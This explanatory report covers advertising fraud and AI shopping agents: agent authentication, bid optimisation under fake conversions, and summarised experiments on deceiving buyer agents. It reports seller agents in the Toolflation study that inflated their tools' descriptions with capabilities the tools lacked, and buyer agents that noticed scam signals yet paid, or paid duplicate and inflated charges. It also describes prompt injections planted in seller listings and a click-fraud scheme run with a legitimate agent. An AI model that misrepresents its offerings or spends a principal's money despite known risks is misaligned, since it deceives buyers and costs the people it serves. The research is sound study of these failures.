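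An honest agent's visit may still be worth less to an advertiser than a person's. A brand that pays for impressions wants people to remember it, but an agent that reads a page's code may never process the ad's image. Agents can also produce clicks with much less effort. A person might look at three shops before buying a pair of shoes, but an agent could look at 40. If a shop earns $60 from each sale and pays $2 per click, it needs one buyer in every 30 clicks to break even. At one in 40, each click brings in $1.50, so the shop loses 50 cents per click even though every click came from a shopper's agent.

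The written rules don't settle whether an honest AI agent counts as invalid traffic. The rules Adalytics quotes give "custom automation software" as an example of sophisticated invalid traffic, which, read literally, would include an AI agent. But the rule on data centres makes an exception for "virtual machine legitimate browsing", which could describe an agent running on a rented server. IAB Tech Lab's guidance for ad auctions, as Adalytics quotes it, recommends that both sides reject traffic they suspect is non-human, and makes no exception for a shopper's agent. An agent in a data centre therefore seems more likely to fail the filters than the same software running in its user's own browser, even if both are making the same purchase.

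The Media Rating Council's *MRC Guidance on Existing Standards for AI Use in Media Measurement* (2026), published in July, lists "human-involved" agent traffic among its unresolved "grey-areas". In November the council said it would publish the first part of a draft standard on AI for comment in the first quarter of 2027 and the second by mid-2027, which is later than the July timetable (Rijo, 2026, *Media Rating Council sets Q1 2027 draft for first AI measurement standards*). The Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade group, has been working on who should get credit when AI influences a purchase, and planned to release a framework on 12 November (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *IAB drafts AI advertising measurement framework as agents replace human clicks*).

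Classifying traffic only as valid or invalid may be the wrong approach. If platforms reported agent traffic separately, an advertiser could decline to pay for agents' impressions, bid less for their clicks and pay in full for the sales they complete. That would work only if agents identified themselves honestly.

### Signing a visit

Many bots don't identify themselves, and some use the names of well-known AI products. American publishers have asked Congress to require AI bots that copy web pages to identify themselves (Rijo, 2026, *Publishers ask Congress to force AI bots to say who they are*). But any program can put any name in its user agent, so a name is useful only if the website can check it.

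Web Bot Auth, a proposed internet standard that Cloudflare helped to develop, makes the check possible with digital signatures. It works in three steps:

1. The company that runs the agent creates a pair of matching keys. It keeps one secret and publishes the other on its own website.
2. With each request, the agent uses the secret key to sign a short statement containing the name of the site it is visiting and the time at which the signature expires.
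3. The site fetches the published key and checks that it matches the signature.

An impostor can copy the agent's name but can't produce the signature, and a stolen signature works only until it expires. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, applies the same method to shopping. It lets a shop check that Visa has approved the agent and see whether the agent is there to browse or to pay. It can also pass on details that help the shop recognise the customer.

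This is a real improvement for honest agents, because a website no longer has to infer what a visitor is from mouse movements or a data-centre address. A valid signature shows who sent the visit, but it can't establish that the visitor and the website are independent of each other, or that the advertiser gained anything. The wash-trading tests for agent payments exist because of these two gaps.

A website owner could exploit this with a legitimate agent. Suppose he pays $20 a month for one and tells it to visit his site 30 times a day and choose one ad to follow each time. If he receives 14 cents per click, the agent's 900 monthly clicks are worth $126, and he profits if advertisers pay for more than 16 per cent of them. Every click carries a genuine signature from the agent's provider, a well-known company. The provider could see that all 900 clicks came from one customer, but the advertiser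 would see only that the agent was real.

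## What happens when an algorithm moves money to whatever scores best?

Automated ad buying is the longest-running case of software that spends money on measured outcomes, and it began long before anyone gave a language model money to spend. An advertiser gives the software a budget and a goal, such as getting as many sales as possible for no more than $20 each. The software then bids in far more auctions than a person could follow, and nobody approves the individual purchases.

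Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *LBM*, define the task as winning the most valuable set of impressions within certain limits. Total spending has to stay within the budget, and the average cost of a conversion, such as a sale or a completed form, has to stay under a cap. With one such cap, the best bid for an impression is

bid = λ₀·v + λ₁·p·C

Here v is what the impression is worth to the advertiser, p is the expected number of conversions from it (usually a small fraction), and C is the cap. The weights λ₀ and λ₁ control how aggressively the software bids, and ad platforms adjust them perhaps every half hour.

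The bidder has to predict v and p from the conversions it has already recorded, so a seller who fakes conversions raises the bids for its own ad space.

### How a false bargain attracts the budget

Suppose an insurer has $1,000 to spend on advertising and counts each request for a quote as a conversion. Website A costs it $20 per conversion, and all the requests are real. Website B costs $10 per reported conversion, but 80 per cent of its requests come from bots. The bidder tries both sites, then moves money towards Website B because its reported cost is lower.

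| Spent at A and B | Reported requests | Cost per reported request | Real requests | Cost per real request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 and $0 | 50 | $20.00 | 50 | $20.00 |
| $500 and $500 | 75 | $13.33 | 35 | $28.57 |
| $200 and $800 | 90 | $11.11 | 26 | $38.46 |
| $0 and $1,000 | 100 | $10.00 | 20 | $50.00 |

The insurer ends up with 20 real requests instead of 50, while its reports show costs falling by half. A stricter cap of $15 per conversion would make things worse, because A would fail on its own and B would pass easily.

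Without the bots, B would cost $50 per conversion and lose the insurer's business. It needs 1.5 fake requests for every real one to match A's $20, and with more than that, it looks cheaper than A. B profits from the fakes even if the insurer pays per click rather than per conversion. The 80 fake requests bring B $1,000 that would otherwise have gone to A, or $12.50 for each fake.

People make this mistake too, as eBay did when its two best-paid affiliates were stuffing cookies, but software makes it faster. A bidder can move money every half hour, while the insurer may take days to find out that nobody answers the phone numbers on the forms. If the insurer's staff called 20 people from each site, they could expect to find 20 real customers from A and four from B, and then give the bidder the correct costs. Real conversions can also mislead a bidder that ignores whether the ads caused them,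 because people who were going to buy anyway are cheap to convert.

### How often does it happen?

Little public evidence shows how much money bidders lose this way. The advertiser knows which customers were real and the platform knows how its software responded, but outsiders rarely see both.

There is better evidence that fakes get into the data. *Measuring, fingerprinting and catching click-spam in ad networks* used data from ten ad networks and identified seven ongoing attacks that the major networks weren't catching. It also imitated 20 kinds of attack, including some used by botnets and by sites that pay people to click, and no network stopped all of them. The study was about clicks, though, and did not measure how bidding software reacted to them.

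Smart pricing makes up for some worthless clicks, and *You Must Have Clicked on this Ad by Mistake!* (2018) proposes a similar discount for phone apps where people often tap ads by accident. The discount depends on how an app's share of intentional clicks compares with that of the best app in the network. If 90 per cent of clicks are intentional in the best app and 45 per cent in another, a click that normally costs $1 would cost 50 cents in the second app.

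The discount works because someone who taps an ad by accident isn't trying to look like a customer. But a fraudster whose income depends on the measure would have a bot stay on the page or fill in the form.

### Making a fake click cancel itself out

Search engines also learn from clicks that may be fake. They choose which ad to show by multiplying each advertiser's bid per click by the ad's estimated click-through rate, the chance that a person who sees it will click. Suppose one advertiser bids $3 and has an estimated rate of 2 per cent, for a score of 6 cents per impression, and the runner-up scores 4 cents. The winner pays the runner-up's score divided by the winner's own rate, which is $2 per click. *Improved Online Learning Algorithms for CTR Prediction in Ad Auctions* (2024) gives the same pricing rule.

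A fake click costs this advertiser $2 immediately. It also raises the ad's estimated click-through rate, which makes later clicks cheaper. In 2005, Immorlica, Jain and colleagues proved in *Click Fraud Resistant Methods for Learning Click-Through Rates* that the two effects cancel out if the search engine estimates the rate by counting the impressions between clicks.

In the simplest version, the estimated rate is one divided by the number of impressions since the last click. If a click arrives after 50 impressions, the rate is 1/50 and the price is 4 cents × 50, or $2. So each click costs the advertiser 4 cents for every impression since the previous click.

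Suppose a fraudster loads the page after the first 20 of those impressions and clicks. That click covers 21 impressions, including the fraudster's own, and costs 84 cents. The real click comes 30 impressions later and costs $1.20. The advertiser pays $2.04 in total, so the fake click costs the advertiser 4 cents instead of $2.

The general proof also spreads the price of each click over the impressions before it. The search engine can give more weight to recent history, as long as the weight of an impression depends only on how many clicks have followed it. The shares assigned to any one impression then total at most 4 cents, no matter how many of the later clicks are fake. Small differences remain at the start and end of the period, but they shrink towards zero per impression as the period gets longer.

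Some equally sensible methods fail. A search engine might use the share of the last 1,000 impressions that led to a click, for example. An attacker can then alternate between 1,000 impressions with fake clicks and 1,000 without. Each burst of fake clicks begins just after a quiet spell, when the estimated rate is low and the price per click is high. If λ is the real click-through rate and ε is the attacker's share of impressions, the average cost per impression rises by a factor of about

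(1/2 + 1/α) × ln(1 + α), where α = ε / ((1 − ε)λ)

If the real rate is 2 per cent and an attacker supplies 10 per cent of impressions, the advertiser pays about 28 per cent more.

The guarantee covers only a single ad slot that the same advertiser keeps winning while the runner-up's score stays the same. It also doesn't remove the cost of fake impressions. Immorlica and colleagues expected fraudsters to be deterred because, at a click-through rate of 1 per cent, they would need 100 times as many fakes to do the same damage. But the servers of the later TDSS/TDL4 botnet cost its operators almost nothing per fake view, so a site that received even part of the 4 cents could still profit.

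The method wouldn't have protected the insurer either. It limits how much fake clicks add to the bill for one ad slot, but the insurer's bidder had to choose between two websites, which required distinguishing real requests from fake ones.

Immorlica and colleagues suggest using the same idea when advertisers pay by the sale. Advertisers then report their own sales and may be tempted to hide some. If each reported sale pays for all the impressions since the last reported one, hiding a sale only makes the next reported sale more expensive, so advertisers have a reason to report honestly.

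### When fakes change who wins

A dishonest advertiser can also use bots to change which ad wins. The bots can click on its own ad, or load a competitor's ad repeatedly without clicking so that it looks unpopular. *On the Robustness of Epoch-Greedy in Multi-Agent Contextual Bandit Mechanisms* (Xu, Kumar and Abernethy, 2023) studies how much damage this does to epsilon-greedy, a simple learning method that usually shows the ad that has done best so far but sometimes picks one at random to keep learning.

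In the basic version of their model, the total loss compared with always showing the best ad grows roughly as

K^(1/3) × T^(2/3) + C

where K is the number of advertisers, T is the number of rounds, and C is the number of rounds in which someone tampered with the clicks. With eight advertisers and a million rounds, the first part is 20,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Tampering with 1,000 rounds hardly matters. But if bots affect a tenth of all rounds, C is 100,000, five times the ordinary cost of learning, and it keeps growing with traffic.

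Even without bots, keeping advertisers honest about their bids slows learning. *Characterizing Truthful Multi-Armed Bandit Mechanisms* (Babaioff, Sharma and Slivkins, 2008) analyses auctions in which no advertiser can gain by misstating what a click is worth to it. It shows that, with two advertisers, the platform essentially has to ignore the bids in any round whose clicks will affect later choices. The loss then grows with T^(2/3) instead of √T, where T is the number of rounds. Over a million rounds, that is about 10,000 instead of 1,000. The paper leaves out click fraud, which it treats as a separate problem.

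### Learning from sellers who exaggerate

A seller can get more clicks without bots by posting a flattering photograph of a holiday flat, even if guests are disappointed when they arrive. *Bandits Meet Mechanism Design to Combat Clickbait in Online Recommendation* (Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues, 2023) models a platform that repeatedly recommends one of several such sellers. This is a version of the multi-armed bandit problem, in which someone chooses among options with unknown payoffs and learns about each only by trying it.

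Each seller has a fixed value after the click, μ, and chooses its own click rate, s. The seller wants as many clicks as possible, while the platform wants click rates that reflect what people get. One formula for the platform's benefit is

u = sμ − λ(s − μ)²

where λ sets the penalty for a mismatch. With μ = 0.8 and λ = 5, the platform does best when the seller chooses a click rate of 0.88, which gives a benefit of 0.672. If the seller pushes its click rate to 1, the benefit falls to 0.6. (Kleine Buening and colleagues put the difference at 0.1 or more, but their formula gives 0.072.)

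Better information doesn't stop sellers from exaggerating. If the platform already knew every seller's value and always recommended the best one, that seller could exaggerate as much as it liked without losing its place. If the platform also knew the click rates and picked the seller with the highest overall benefit, the best seller could still exaggerate until its overall benefit was barely higher than the runner-up's.

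The researchers' solution, called UCB-S, adds a threat to a standard learning method called UCB:

1. The platform announces the rules, and each seller then settles on a click rate.
2. In each round, the platform recommends the seller whose value after a click could plausibly be the highest.
3. If the user clicks, the platform records what the click turned out to be worth.
4. The platform calculates margins of error for the seller's click rate and value. If the click rate doesn't fit any plausible value, it drops the seller permanently.
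5. If it has dropped every seller, it picks among them at random.

An honest seller is very unlikely to be dropped, but a dishonest one can exaggerate somewhat while the platform is still learning. In a run of 50,000 rounds, the margin of error on a seller's click rate is 15 percentage points after 1,000 recommendations and about 5 points after 10,000. The best sellers get the most recommendations, so they have to stay closest to the honest rate. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the platform's average loss per round shrinks towards zero, and that no method can do much better in the worst case.

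In a simulation, four sellers adjusted their click rates after every 50,000 rounds. Under ordinary UCB, all four kept their rates close to the maximum. Under UCB-S, the best seller moved close to the rate the platform wanted, while the weaker ones exaggerated more. UCB-S did worse than UCB at first because it dropped all the sellers and had to choose at random.

The proof holds only if each seller sets its click rate once and never changes it. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave open whether the method still works when sellers adapt over time. A permanent ban is also a weak threat if the seller can return under another name.

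More importantly for the insurer, UCB-S treats the value it records after a click as genuine. Website B's bots fake that value by clicking and then requesting quotes, so the platform would record B's visitors as valuable and keep recommending the site.

### Language models that set the bids

In 2026 researchers at the Chinese video company Kuaishou published two systems that use language models for bidding. Li and colleagues designed theirs partly because earlier bidding software sometimes raised its bids when costs were already far above the cap, which a person would be unlikely to do. In their system, one language model reviews recent results and reasons about whether to bid higher or lower, and a smaller one turns that advice and the latest figures into exact bid adjustments.

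*HOBA* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) divides bidding into three layers. Once an hour, a language model reads a summary of the campaign, looks up three similar past episodes and sets upper and lower limits for bids. Every two minutes, a second program chooses among several conventional bidding programs, and the chosen one bids in each auction within those limits. At the end of the hour, the language model compares the results with its predictions and stores the lessons.

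In a live test on 4,982 campaigns in December 2025, the spending-weighted share of campaigns that kept to their target cost rose from 90.0 to 93.2 per cent, and the total value of conversions rose by 8.1 per cent. The system did worse than the existing software on campaigns with fewer than three conversions a day, where a few fake conversions could presumably also do the most harm.

Wu and colleagues describe no test with dishonest sellers. They also tried the system on AuctionNet, a bidding benchmark from Alibaba, where it beat the best alternative by 3 to 12 per cent. The score there is the total value of conversions, which the benchmark reduces if they cost more than the target:

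score = value × min{(target cost / actual cost)², 1}

If the insurer's target is $20 and each conversion counts as 1, spending everything at A scores 50 and spending everything at B scores 100. If only the real requests counted, B would score 20 × (20/50)², or 3.2. A bidder could double its score by spending everything at B, the worst choice for the insurer. The live test has the same weakness, since any fake conversions would have counted as successes and the language model might have stored the purchase as a lesson to repeat.

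A language model could in principle notice that something was wrong, for example by comparing the requests with the insurer's call records. Benchmarks for that kind of analysis don't necessarily test whether a model would notice. *AD-Bench* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 225 questions based on real requests from users of an advertising platform, such as how fast costs were growing from week to week. The best model, Claude Opus 4.7 (since superseded), answered 76.9 per cent of the questions correctly on the first try and 61.4 per cent of the hardest ones.

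AD-Bench measures whether an agent can find and calculate a figure, which it needs to do before it can question one. The benchmark's correct answers come from rerunning a human expert's queries on the platform's current data, so an agent that accurately reported an inflated number of clicks would get full marks.

### The dispute over the Ad Context Protocol

The Ad Context Protocol (AdCP) would let an advertiser's agent buy directly from a publisher's agent. Its developer documentation describes tools for finding ad space, placing orders, supplying ads and tracking delivery. Brian O'Kelley, the founder of the ad technology company AppNexus, leads its development with support from six founding firms, according to PPC Land's *Ad Context Protocol (AdCP) launches for advertising automation*.

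Supporters say direct deals would remove layers of middlemen and the computing needed to auction every impression. MediaPost's *Supply-Side Consortium Unveils Agentic Ad Protocol, Invites Ad Industry To Join* adds that agents could pay for engagement or "other value metrics" that suit both sides. *The Advertising Context Protocol*, from Scope3, one of the founding firms, argues that an open standard would keep advertisers from being locked in to one company's system. Digiday reported that the group also planned a non-profit to run the protocol so that no single firm controlled it.

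Fewer middlemen would make some kinds of fraud harder, such as placement laundering and the resale of ZeroAccess's clicks. An agent that deals directly with a publisher is more likely to know whom it is paying. But AdCP's tools run on the publisher's ad server, so the delivery figures may come from the seller unless the buyer arranges for someone else to measure delivery. Paying for engagement would give the seller a reason to inflate those figures.

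The fraud investigator Augustine Fou made a similar objection in December 2025, arguing that AdCP "relies on parties to declare things correctly and honestly", as ads.txt did. Criminals had created fake publishers with their own ads.txt files and broken into real publishers' sites to add themselves to the lists. PPC Land, which reported his comments, notes that AdCP includes checks on authorisation and fraud, but that these depend mainly on accurate declarations. Fou founded the verification firm FouAnalytics, so he has a commercial interest in such doubts.

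Declarations can still be useful if someone checks them. The measurement firm Pixalate compared declared chains of sellers with other records and found that a quarter of the traffic with such declarations failed the check. The rate of invalid traffic was 64 per cent higher in the group that failed than in the rest.

Critics also worry that direct deals would bypass the supply-side platforms that now filter traffic for publishers. An industry study estimated that anti-fraud programmes, in which those platforms take part, saved American advertisers $10.8 billion in 2023. That figure is weak evidence of how much advertisers would lose without the filters, because it comes from applying an estimated fraud rate to total spending, and because one of the study's sponsors, the Trustworthy Accountability Group, runs its own certification programme.

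Agile Brand Guide's *Ad Context Protocol (AdCP)* explains that AdCP's automated tests can confirm whether a vendor's agent supports a particular process, such as placing an order. An agent could pass these tests and still report fake views.

Other objections are commercial. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and The Trade Desk, which run the largest ad-buying platforms, were not among AdCP's founders, and they have little to gain from a protocol that makes it easier for customers to leave. The industry veteran Ari Paparo expects agents to strengthen middlemen, because small publishers lack the technical skill and data to attract buyers on their own. PPC Land's *Ad Context Protocol divides advertising industry on agentic AI standards* reports one early view that no company was forecasting any trade through AdCP. John Hoctor, whose firm was an early member, conceded that letting agents make buying decisions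 was "complicated" and suggested that they start with analysis and measurement.

AdCP also has a rival, the Agentic Advertising Management Protocols (AAMP), from the trade group IAB Tech Lab. Some commentators had described the two as complementary, with AdCP for planning campaigns and AAMP for individual impressions. *AAMP and AdCP overlap on 13 functions, IAB Tech Lab COO says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the group's chief operating officer, Shailley Singh, rejected that description and listed 13 functions that both cover. AAMP includes a public registry of agents, and its buying agent has a step for human approval and keeps an audit trail. Those features could help establish who placed an order and why, but not whether people saw the ads.

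MediaPost's *What Happened To Agentic Media Buying?* (July 2026) found some adoption but also found that the dispute over standards had slowed it. Rijo reports that Jochen Schlosser, Adform's technology chief, sees neither protocol running at scale yet and thinks buyers want agents to assist them rather than act autonomously. Adform sells software to both buyers and sellers and would have to pay to support both standards. Until much more money moves through the protocols, it will be hard to measure whether direct buying by agents increases or reduces fraud.

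## How often do AI buyers fall for false claims and bad charges in experiments?

Researchers have tested AI agents against dishonest sellers mostly in shops and data markets, not in advertising. These sellers can mislead an agent before it chooses, with an inflated rating or a false description, or bill it afterwards for something it doesn't owe. None of the experiments below had an agent pay according to a count that the seller reported, so they are only indirect evidence about that case, but they do give a good idea of which falsehoods an agent can catch.

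### Ratings, badges and position

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop called ACES to test what sways shopping agents. The shop used listings from Amazon, but no one bought anything. Each page showed eight products of one kind, such as staplers, in two rows of four. For each of eight kinds of product, the researchers made 500 versions of the page, randomly changing the positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels. They then asked Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all now out of date, to pick something suitable for a typical person.

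The analysis gives each product a score, and the chance that the agent picks a product is

chance = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all eight products

With GPT-4.1, an extra tenth of a star adds 0.83 to a product's score, which multiplies its odds of being chosen by about 2.3. This would raise a product's chance of being chosen from 10 per cent to 20 per cent. With the other two models, the chance would rise from 10 per cent to 15 or 16 per cent.

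It is not hard to raise a product's rating by a tenth of a star with fake reviews. A product with 200 reviews and an average of 4.4 needs 40 fake five-star reviews to reach 4.5. The higher rating would roughly double its sales to agents running GPT-4.1, even before counting the effect of having more reviews.

Labels also affected the agents' choices. If a product had a 10 per cent chance of being chosen, an "Overall Pick" badge from the shop raised that to between 20 and 43 per cent, depending on the model, while a "Sponsored" label lowered it to 8 or 9 per cent. All three models favoured the top row. If all eight products were identical, Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the second product in the top row about 27 per cent of the time and the one at the bottom right 4.5 per cent of the time. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference.

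Allouah and colleagues also had a language model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the agents, without inventing any features. The product's market share rose by 3 to 6 percentage points on average. Most rewrites had no clear effect, but a quarter produced large gains, up to 24 points for a phone cover.

Relying on ratings is sensible if they are honest, and people do it too. The researchers also planted no clues, such as a burst of identical reviews, for a careful buyer to notice. The experiment therefore measured how much a seller would gain from a better rating, but did not test whether an agent could recognise a fake one.

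### False credentials and fake emergencies

In Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, some of the sellers lied outright. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, simulated a market in which customers' agents looked for a restaurant or a contractor, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents and paid. All the customers and businesses were invented. The paper lists six strategies for a business's description, one of which is an honest control. The other five were:

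- fake credentials, such as a listing in the Michelin guide
- invented reviews and customer numbers
- scare stories about food poisoning at competitors
- a basic prompt injection, which is text dressed up as an instruction to the agent, ordering it to choose this business
- a stronger injection that announced an emergency and said competitors had closed or were under investigation

Claude Sonnet 4.5 ignored practically all of this. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash ignored most of it, typically sending the lying business an average of less than one payment out of a possible three. Gemini's average rose to 1.6 payments under the stronger injection in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, did much worse. Prompt injections often diverted all of their payments, and the small models also fell for the credentials and reviews.

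Even agents that resisted false claims were not good shoppers. Every model preferred the first offer it received, accepting it 60 to 100 per cent of the time, and almost never took the third. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions. A business could therefore beat a better or cheaper competitor by replying faster, without saying anything false.

### When every seller promises everything

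Both of those experiments used made-up markets and models from 2025 or earlier. *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on real tools that collect data from Amazon or Instagram. It used ten popular tools for each platform from the Apify store, where developers sell such programs. Of the Amazon tools, the best two could answer 92 and 83 per cent of the test questions, and four could answer none.

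The researchers knew this because they had already run every tool on 30 products or accounts, looking for 12 pieces of information about each, such as price or follower count. This gave 360 questions per platform. On Amazon, a buyer that picked a tool at random would get an answer to 28 per cent of the questions, and one that always picked the right tool would get an answer to 98 per cent.

The market then ran for 20 rounds:

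1. The first round used the descriptions that the tools' developers had written.
2. Before each later round, a seller agent for each tool could rewrite its description, in at most 300 characters. It saw a real sample of the tool's output, every competitor's description and the number of buyers each tool had attracted.
3. A buyer agent received one question and the ten descriptions in random order, and chose a tool. It saw no developer names, usage figures or prices, and remembered nothing from earlier questions.
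4. The researchers looked up whether the chosen tool had returned the answer in their earlier runs.

The tools and their output were real, but the market was simulated. Choosing a tool involved no payment, and nobody published the new descriptions. The sellers' prompt set the objective "to be selected more often in the next round" and included nothing about honesty.

Each market had ten sellers, all running on the same model, and five models were tested in this role. The buyers were Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5, and Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol. With all five seller models, the tool descriptions came to promise more, including information that the tools usually failed to return. Tang and colleagues call this "toolflation".

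With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the seller, the average Amazon description went from promising 0.4 pieces of information that the tool didn't return for most products to promising 5.6, out of the 12 in the test. The sellers also copied whichever descriptions were attracting the most buyers, until they all sounded alike. The buyers then chose the first tool in the list 61 to 79 per cent of the time. Their success rate on Amazon questions fell from 89 per cent to about 30, barely better than choosing at random. On Instagram questions it fell from 77 per cent to 40, where random choice would have given 35.

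One of the Amazon tools was a database of sellers' contact details, which could not answer any of the questions. No buyer chose it while its description was accurate. In the fourth round of rewriting, its seller agent began presenting it as a product-data tool, and in later rounds up to 53 of 360 buyers chose it. The seller returned to a truthful description twice, and both times it lost its buyers until it imitated the product tools' descriptions again.

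Buyers did well under the other four seller models (Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash). Their success rose in 11 of the 16 markets and never ended more than seven points below where it started. These sellers exaggerated too, but most of what they added appeared in their tool's sample output, and a longer list of true features helps a buyer choose. Sellers of useless tools also kept describing the tools' actual purpose, which made them easy to avoid. Buyers chose them at most 18 times out of 7,200 in any one of these markets.

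The same two agents did the buying in every market, so differences between buyers can't explain the good results. The buyers did well because the sellers didn't lie, although lying would have been profitable. The best tool still often lost business. Its share of Amazon choices fell from about 63 per cent to 21 per cent when DeepSeek's model wrote the descriptions, though the buyers it lost chose other tools that worked.

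In a shorter rerun, the Amazon buyers' success rate was 41 per cent. It rose to 94 per cent when the Gemini sellers were told to describe only what their tool returned, and fell to 30 per cent when they were told instead that their revenue depended entirely on being chosen. A developer who wants more customers has little reason to add the first instruction, and the buyer can't write the seller's instructions.

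Several of the researchers work at Google or Google DeepMind, whose model had the worst result. They also used that model to identify the promises in each description, but when they checked a sample of its decisions with Claude Opus 5, at least 97 per cent matched. The main limitation is that each market contained only one seller model. A real market would mix honest and dishonest sellers, and the experiment can't show how many dishonest ones it takes to spoil buyers' choices.

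### Paying for the same thing twice

*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested the next stage, when the agent pays. The study gave 12 models 80 tasks each, such as valuing a few companies from share prices and company filings, with a small budget for buying the data. The agents' payments through x402 settled in real digital dollars, but the sellers were simulated and all used the same wallet.

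Some sellers cheated by quoting more than their listed price, delivering the wrong data, or asking the agent to pay again for something it had already bought. An agent could catch most of this by checking the price list and its purchase history.

Agents paid a second charge in 52 of the 108 cases where a seller asked for one. They accepted a price above the listed price in 60 of 343 cases. The results varied widely between models. In the table, the dishonest-seller tasks are the 26 built around cheating, and the cost covers both running the model and buying the data.

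| Model | Tasks passed (of 80) | Dishonest-seller tasks passed (of 26) | Traps that worked | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 79 | 26 | 0% | $1.15 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 25 | 0.8% | $1.43 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 79 | 25 | 0.8% | $0.28 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 78 | 26 | 0% | $0.26 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78 | 25 | 0% | $0.76 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 72 | 20 | 2.4% | $1.97 |
| Beam 1.0 | 61 | 16 | 13.2% | $0.13 |
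| GLM 5.3 | 60 | 12 | 11.8% | $0.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 58 | 7 | 8.0% | $0.44 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 56 | 12 | 18.3% | $0.31 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 | 9 | 31.4% | $0.28 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36 | 2 | 28.1% | $0.07 |

More expensive models were not reliably more careful. Gemini 4 Argon passed 79 tasks at about the same cost as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which passed 49. Models from the same company also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests to pay twice, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 agreed to all nine.

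A failed task didn't necessarily cost the client money. In one published example, a seller asked for a second payment of a tenth of a cent for a company filing the agent had already bought at that price. Opus 5.5 refused and bought the filing from another seller for a full cent. Sonnet 5.5 paid again, which left its client 0.9 cents better off than Opus 5.5's, but the benchmark failed it for the duplicate payment. Refusing is probably the better habit, because a seller who gets away with this will try it again. But the count of 52 repeat payments is a poor measure of how much money clients lost. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) measures losses more directly, as the share of an agent's spending that goes to fraudulent suppliers, which make up 152 of its 576 simulated suppliers.

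Running a careful buyer also cost far more than the data. The data budget in that example was 2.4 cents, while even Gemini 4 Argon averaged 28 cents a task, though that covered the financial analysis as well as the checking.

Chen and colleagues ran each model only once on each task. They work for BlockRun, which operates the gateway the test agents used to reach their models, so they have a commercial interest in people trusting agents with money.

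Checking sellers' identities would not have prevented most of these payments. In *Agentic Commerce Bench*, Srivastava and Paul (2026) point out that a genuine seller who delivers a real service but charges 30 per cent above its listed price passes every identity check. Six of the 20 kinds of fraud in their benchmark work this way.

### Tricks on the checkout page

On an ordinary shopping site, the bad charge may be on the page itself. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, Shi, Fang and Chen (2026) added seven kinds of trick to a mock shop and gave 45 shopping tasks to five models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-5.1 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. One trick added an unrequested item, such as a donation, to the basket. Another overstated the total by 20 per cent.

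Although the agents' instructions included a warning that websites might not be trustworthy, all five models fell for both tricks every time they reached them. After the researchers added explicit rules to check the basket and the total before paying, the agents paid for the extra item in only 11 to 27 per cent of cases, but still paid the inflated total in 75 to 100 per cent. GPT-5.1 missed every 20 per cent overcharge, though it did better when the total was one and a half times or twice the correct amount.

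The rules also made some agents worse at shopping. When the shop added items to the basket, GPT-5.1 completed 53 per cent of its purchases with the general warning but only 9 per cent with the rules.

Yang, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Before Acting, Change the State*, repeated the test with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which fell for the tricks in 37.5 per cent of 315 cases. This isn't directly comparable with the earlier rates, which left out runs that ended before the trick appeared. Yang and colleagues note that two of the tricks, the inflated total and a link to the wrong site, left the agent no safe way to finish its task. Without those two, the rate was 17.8 per cent, which implies about 87 per cent for the pair. An agent trying to complete a purchase therefore seems to do worst when it should abandon the task.

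The researchers then added a program that works out what a click would do before the agent makes it. If the basket contains a warranty that the user didn't ask for, the program removes the warranty and lets the agent continue. With this program, the tricks worked in one case out of 315, and the agent completed 41 per cent of the purchases, down from 48 per cent.

### Noticing a scam and paying anyway

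An agent that notices a problem may still pay. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 363 scam websites that people had reported, including fake shops, investment schemes and rental frauds. The websites ran on the researchers' own machines and took no real money. Six current models, mostly the smaller and cheaper ones in their makers' ranges, completed the fraudulent transaction in 11 per cent (GPT-5.6 Luna) to 35 per cent (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) of attempts.

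When the researchers showed the same models the same websites and asked whether they were scams, the models correctly identified 97 per cent. In 45 per cent of the cases where an agent completed the transaction, it had first mentioned a specific risk. For example, one agent noted that a website charged 200 roubles to release a bonus of 100, and then paid. Agents that went ahead despite a concern mostly said that the user had asked for the purchase, and some treated a spending limit as permission to pay unexpected fees. Agents went ahead in 28 per cent of scams that required a payment, but only 2 per cent of those that required passwords, card details or access to a digital wallet.

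In tests on three of the models, a one-sentence warning that some websites may be scams cut the scams' success rate by 24 percentage points. It also made the models slightly less likely to complete purchases on honest websites.

Real scams may be harder to spot than the ones Wu and colleagues tested. They made sure every website showed a sign of the fraud before the agent paid, and they had to add that sign themselves to about half of the sites. A shop that looks normal but never sends the goods would give the agent no such sign.

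### Would better models be enough?

The evidence suggests that better models will solve much of the problem of bad charges. The five best models in the Agent Money Benchmark failed only 7 of their 400 payment tasks. In the simulated market with fake credentials, the stronger models already resisted most lies in 2025. An agent that can see the receipt, the price list or the basket can catch the fraud by checking it and acting on what it finds, and models are improving at both.

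Toolflation is different, because its buyers were already strong models. They had succeeded on about 90 per cent of the Amazon questions with honest enough sellers, and did little better than chance once the descriptions stopped meaning anything. Suppose a share π of tools can answer a question and all of them say so. If a share g of the remaining tools falsely say the same, the chance that a tool making the claim can answer is

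π / (π + (1 − π)g)

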